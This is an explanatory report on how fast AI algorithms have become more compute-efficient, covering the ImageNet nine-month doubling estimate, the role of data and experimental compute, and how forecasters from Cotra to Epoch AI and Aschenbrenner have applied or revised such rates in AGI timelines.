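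On ImageNet, the closest parallel is the move from convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet, to vision transformers. That move came only around 2020, so it can't explain the rapid gains of the early years. But ResNet's main contribution was to make very deep networks trainable, which helps little when there is only enough compute for a shallow one. The nine-month figure therefore probably depends on scale to some extent, though the language experiments can't be used to estimate how much.

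### Better data

Algorithmic progress is a residual in the formula, so it also includes any gains from better data. Beren Millidge has argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in language models comes from better data, in a piece shared on LessWrong as *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing model designs from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Most of the improvement came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

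Training a language model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess at the contributions: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

Gains from better data can also depend on compute that isn't counted. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

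This objection is weaker for ImageNet than for language. More than half of the networks in the study learned from the same 1.28 million images, so better photographs can't explain the differences among them. The objection is stronger for the large recent networks, whose developers used other collections. Since the formula counts images without regard to quality, it would attribute gains from a better-chosen collection to a better algorithm.

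### Does compute cause algorithmic progress?

Even a perfect estimate of the trend would not settle the dispute on LessWrong over what happens if compute stops growing. Erdil and Besiroglu recorded the training compute of each published network but not the compute its developers spent on failed attempts, so no one can tell from their data how much algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

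The reader who thought that progress would stall without more compute cited the shortcut connections between layers that made ResNet work. This reader said researchers had the idea as early as 1989 but could do nothing with it until they had enough compute to see that it was good. The reader who held that most experiments are small replied that researchers try a change on small models, extrapolate the trend, and know fairly well how a large run will turn out before they start it.

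The evidence is mixed. The opposing reader cited Hoffmann and colleagues' work on balancing model size against training data, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this correction took until 2022 partly because finding it required many very large training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

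Spending figures don't resolve the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. But the estimate counts any training that did not directly produce a released model as an experiment, so it doesn't show how large each experiment was. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

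The answer also depends on the kind of halt. A cap on the largest training runs would still let researchers run more and more small experiments, while a stop to all growth in compute would not. Some improvements only help at large scales that developers could not reach under a cap, so the cap would be more effective than the historical trend suggests. Forethought draws this conclusion about a proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, whose designers had assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year.

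## How have AI forecasts used the figure, and did it carry over to language models?

Forecasters want to know how fast algorithms are improving for AI that could do most human work, but the nine-month figure covers only image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Some of the methods behind the figure help networks learn almost anything, while others may only raise ImageNet scores. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula counts both as algorithmic progress.

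A reader on LessWrong asked what the estimate meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. One of the two authors guessed that progress toward AGI would be slower, citing experiments on networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their images. These networks score worse on ImageNet but adapt better to more varied image collections, so the author concluded that much of the progress on ImageNet is of little use elsewhere.

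Researchers also get faster feedback on ImageNet because they can try a change, see the new score and adjust. Nobody can directly measure whether a change brings AGI closer. The author expected progress across a broad field, such as computer vision or language processing, to carry over better, but still advised against basing AGI forecasts on a point estimate of around one doubling a year. Several forecasters have used such estimates anyway, and only some applied a correction.

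### Cotra's slower rate

The argument about feedback came from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on "biological anchors" was among the most influential AI forecasts of its time. Cotra used quantities such as the computing power of the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI, then estimated when developers would have that much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this kind of forecast back to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. Cotra added algorithmic progress to this approach by forecasting effective compute instead of raw compute.

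Erdil and Besiroglu had not yet done their study, so Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months and lengthened it to about two and a half years, equivalent to progress of some 30% a year. Scott Alexander quotes the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on image classifiers, but could improve a human-level AI only indirectly, through stand-ins such as classifiers and language models. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra admitted to having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast, and expected many readers to want a different number.

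Alexander blames this number for most of the forecast's error. Cotra's median date for AGI was around 2050, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. In 2025, John Crox compared Epoch's data with the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3. In Epoch's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

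Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, and says measured progress can be ten times faster on hard ones. But most of that tenfold difference probably comes from the ceiling in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Cotra's correction is a more certain cause, though it explains only part of the error. Without it, the 16-month doubling time would have given a factor of 1.7 a year, closing about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The uncorrected nine-month figure would have closed about 80%. This comparison treats 3 as the true factor, but that is itself an uncertain estimate based on language models.

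In Davidson's 2023 model, AI could speed up AI research. He cited a recent Epoch estimate of ten months for ImageNet, evidently Erdil and Besiroglu's, and suspected that language models were improving even faster. But according to Astral Codex Ten, his model used a rate close to Cotra's.

### Epoch's Direct Approach model

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single value rather than a range. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) uses ranges throughout to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

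The model first estimates how much compute would train an AI whose scientific writing an expert judge could not reliably tell from a human's. It then simulates the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms many times, and counts how often effective compute passes the requirement by a given year. Three quantities determine the contribution from algorithms:

- The base rate is Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775.
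- A transfer multiplier adjusts for the difference between image classifiers and transformative AI. Epoch's staff supplied it in a poll. Its median is about 0.66, and its 80% interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.24, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that progress is faster than on ImageNet.
- A ceiling limits the total gain, since exponential growth can't continue forever. Its median, also from a staff poll, is about 5.2 OOM, or 160,000-fold.

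Multiplying the base rate by the median multiplier gives about 0.27 OOM a year, a doubling time of nearly 14 months. From 2022 to 2030, algorithms would become about 130 times as efficient, compared with 1,600 times at the full ImageNet rate. At 0.27 OOM a year, the gain would not reach the median ceiling until the early 2040s, so the ceiling hardly matters before 2030 in a typical simulation.

With its default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median year of 2029. Epoch AI presents these numbers as the output of a simple extrapolation and warns against reading them as its authors' overall views.

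Until 31 July 2023, Epoch AI also took the base rate from a staff poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. It then replaced the poll with Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet estimate, and in October 2023 it changed the interval from 0.21–0.65 to its present range. How much the switch to the ImageNet estimate changed the forecast is hard to say, because Epoch AI revised the compute requirement on the same day it replaced the poll.

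The model's technical appendix still lists a bell curve centred on 0.55 OOM a year, with the same 80% interval as the poll. If the published results came from that curve, the median rate would be about 0.37 OOM a year instead of 0.27. The appendix is probably out of date, since its figures for spending growth also match a range that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. Either way, the forecast depends heavily on staff judgement, because the base rate comes from data but the multiplier that cuts it by a third does not.

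### Forecasts with and without a correction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied no such multiplier in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He added up orders of magnitude of effective compute, expecting about 0.5 a year from larger training runs and another 0.5 from better algorithms, plus gains from "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step.

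For the algorithmic rate, he cited Erdil and Besiroglu and reproduced their chart, saying that the best data comes from ImageNet. He projected about 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic gains over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, with a range of 1 to 3. Rounding 0.4 OOM a year up to 0.5 raises the gain over four years from 40-fold to 100-fold. The paper's average yearly rate converts to 0.44 OOM, which makes the rounding easier to defend and gives a 57-fold gain over the same period.

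| Rate | OOM per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0.12 | 3-fold |
| Direct Approach model, median | 0.27 | 12-fold |
| Nine-month doubling time | 0.40 | 40-fold |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.50 | 100-fold |

The uncertainty in the original estimate matters more than the choice of correction, which matters more than the rounding. Over four years, the paper's 95% interval runs from about 4-fold to nearly 12,000-fold. Aschenbrenner's range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold is much narrower, though he also had evidence from language models that was not available to Epoch AI in 2023.

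In mid-2025, a writer on LessWrong checked the projection against public information and judged it roughly on track. The writer estimated that, since GPT-4, better training procedures had brought a 1.5-fold gain, designs that activate only part of the network for each input a 2-fold gain, and better data a 1.2-fold gain, for a total of about 3.5-fold. The most optimistic published claims added up to about 10-fold. The writer derived a rate of 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year from these totals, but considered anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

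This is weak support. The calculation assumes that the gains took 15 months, but 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Over 27 months, the same gains come to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year. One reader also objected that many researchers announce training procedures with large savings, but few of these are used in big training runs. But leading laboratories keep many of their improvements secret, so a list of public ones could miss a lot.

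*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023), an essay on whether investment in AI might collapse, used the ImageNet estimate more cautiously in a simple forecast of transformative AI. Grunewald kept the whole interval of 4 to 25 months and assumed that doubling times would be 50% longer for transformers. That assumption would lengthen the nine-month figure to 13.5 months, almost the same as the median in the Direct Approach model. Assuming a requirement of 10^35 FLOP at 2022 efficiency, Grunewald forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 80% by 2045.

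In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, one reader asked whether "4 to 25 months" was a typo, because such a broad range seemed useless. Another thought recent work had already shown that the slower rate for transformers was wrong. A reader elsewhere warned that early dates in forecasts based on compute often come from assuming fast algorithmic progress, even though researchers don't understand its rate or causes well.

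### The same method applied to language models

In 2024, Epoch tested directly whether the figure carried over to language models. Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. As with ImageNet, they fitted a formula based on scaling laws.

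"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is almost a threefold gain each year, slightly faster than on ImageNet. The result showed no sign of the slowdown that Grunewald and Epoch's staff had assumed, though the staff's multiplier was for transformative AI, which is much harder than predicting text.

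The estimate later became less precise. Parker Whitfill found an error in the code, but Ho says the error did not change the numbers much. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho keeps the central estimate of threefold a year but uses updated data to calculate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. That is a doubling time of about 2 to 21 months, a range nearly as wide as the ImageNet interval.

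The agreement between 8 and 9 months is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The two studies share authors and a method, so they could share the same biases, including those from differences between developers and savings that grow with scale. The intervals are also wide enough that the true rates could differ severalfold. Predicting text is another narrow task with quick feedback, so a match between the two is weak evidence about progress towards AGI.

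The studies also differ on what improved. On ImageNet, better algorithms mostly acted like more compute. In language, Ho and colleagues found that most of the gain came from using data, rather than parameters, more efficiently. They call this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result while the overall rate stayed fairly stable. The two breakdowns use different categories, but they give little reason to think the similar rates have a common cause.

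### Faster estimates since 2025

Later studies of language models mostly found faster progress. One common method finds models that reach the same level of capability with less and less compute, and measures how quickly the requirement falls. It doesn't assume a scaling law, but each trend depends on only a few models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

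Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average across capability levels was 60-fold. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year.

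*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, takes a statistical approach closer to the ImageNet paper's. The researchers relate their capability score, which combines 38 benchmarks, to training compute:

Capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The rate of progress again depends on a ratio, the yearly rise in b divided by k. The researchers estimated k differently, by comparing models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share their algorithms and data, so the comparison separates the effect of compute from that of time. Separating the two was a central difficulty on ImageNet.

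The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain in efficiency was therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. However, only three model families had enough data, and their estimates differed. The first two generations of Llama gave 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain why. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

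Ho also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), again of threefold a year. The table shows these estimates as the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

| Estimate | Central factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
| Epoch's 2024 language study, updated | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
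| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Scher, expected for the next year | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Ho's guess of tenfold a year implies a halving time of 3.6 months. The guess is higher than Epoch's 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The 2024 study covered only the initial training on text. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some mathematics and science benchmarks. Progress may also have sped up since 2023, in which case both numbers could be right for their own periods.

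Other evidence from Ho suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and is not very different in design. Ho thinks better data and efficiency gains that grow with scale could explain much of that difference, but doubts that they explain all of it.

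The worry about ImageNet also applies to these estimates, because developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't help with real work. Ho lowers the estimate only slightly for this, because models can apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

Newer forecasts mostly use the threefold rate from language models. In a 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model on LessWrong, that rate and Epoch's faster trend for training compute moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A separate assumption about how much AI research existing systems could automate then moved it to around 2030. Several studies of whether AI could rapidly improve itself also use the threefold rate, a rate that Daniel Eth and Davidson have called too conservative. Tadepalli, however, still used the ImageNet rate in 2026.
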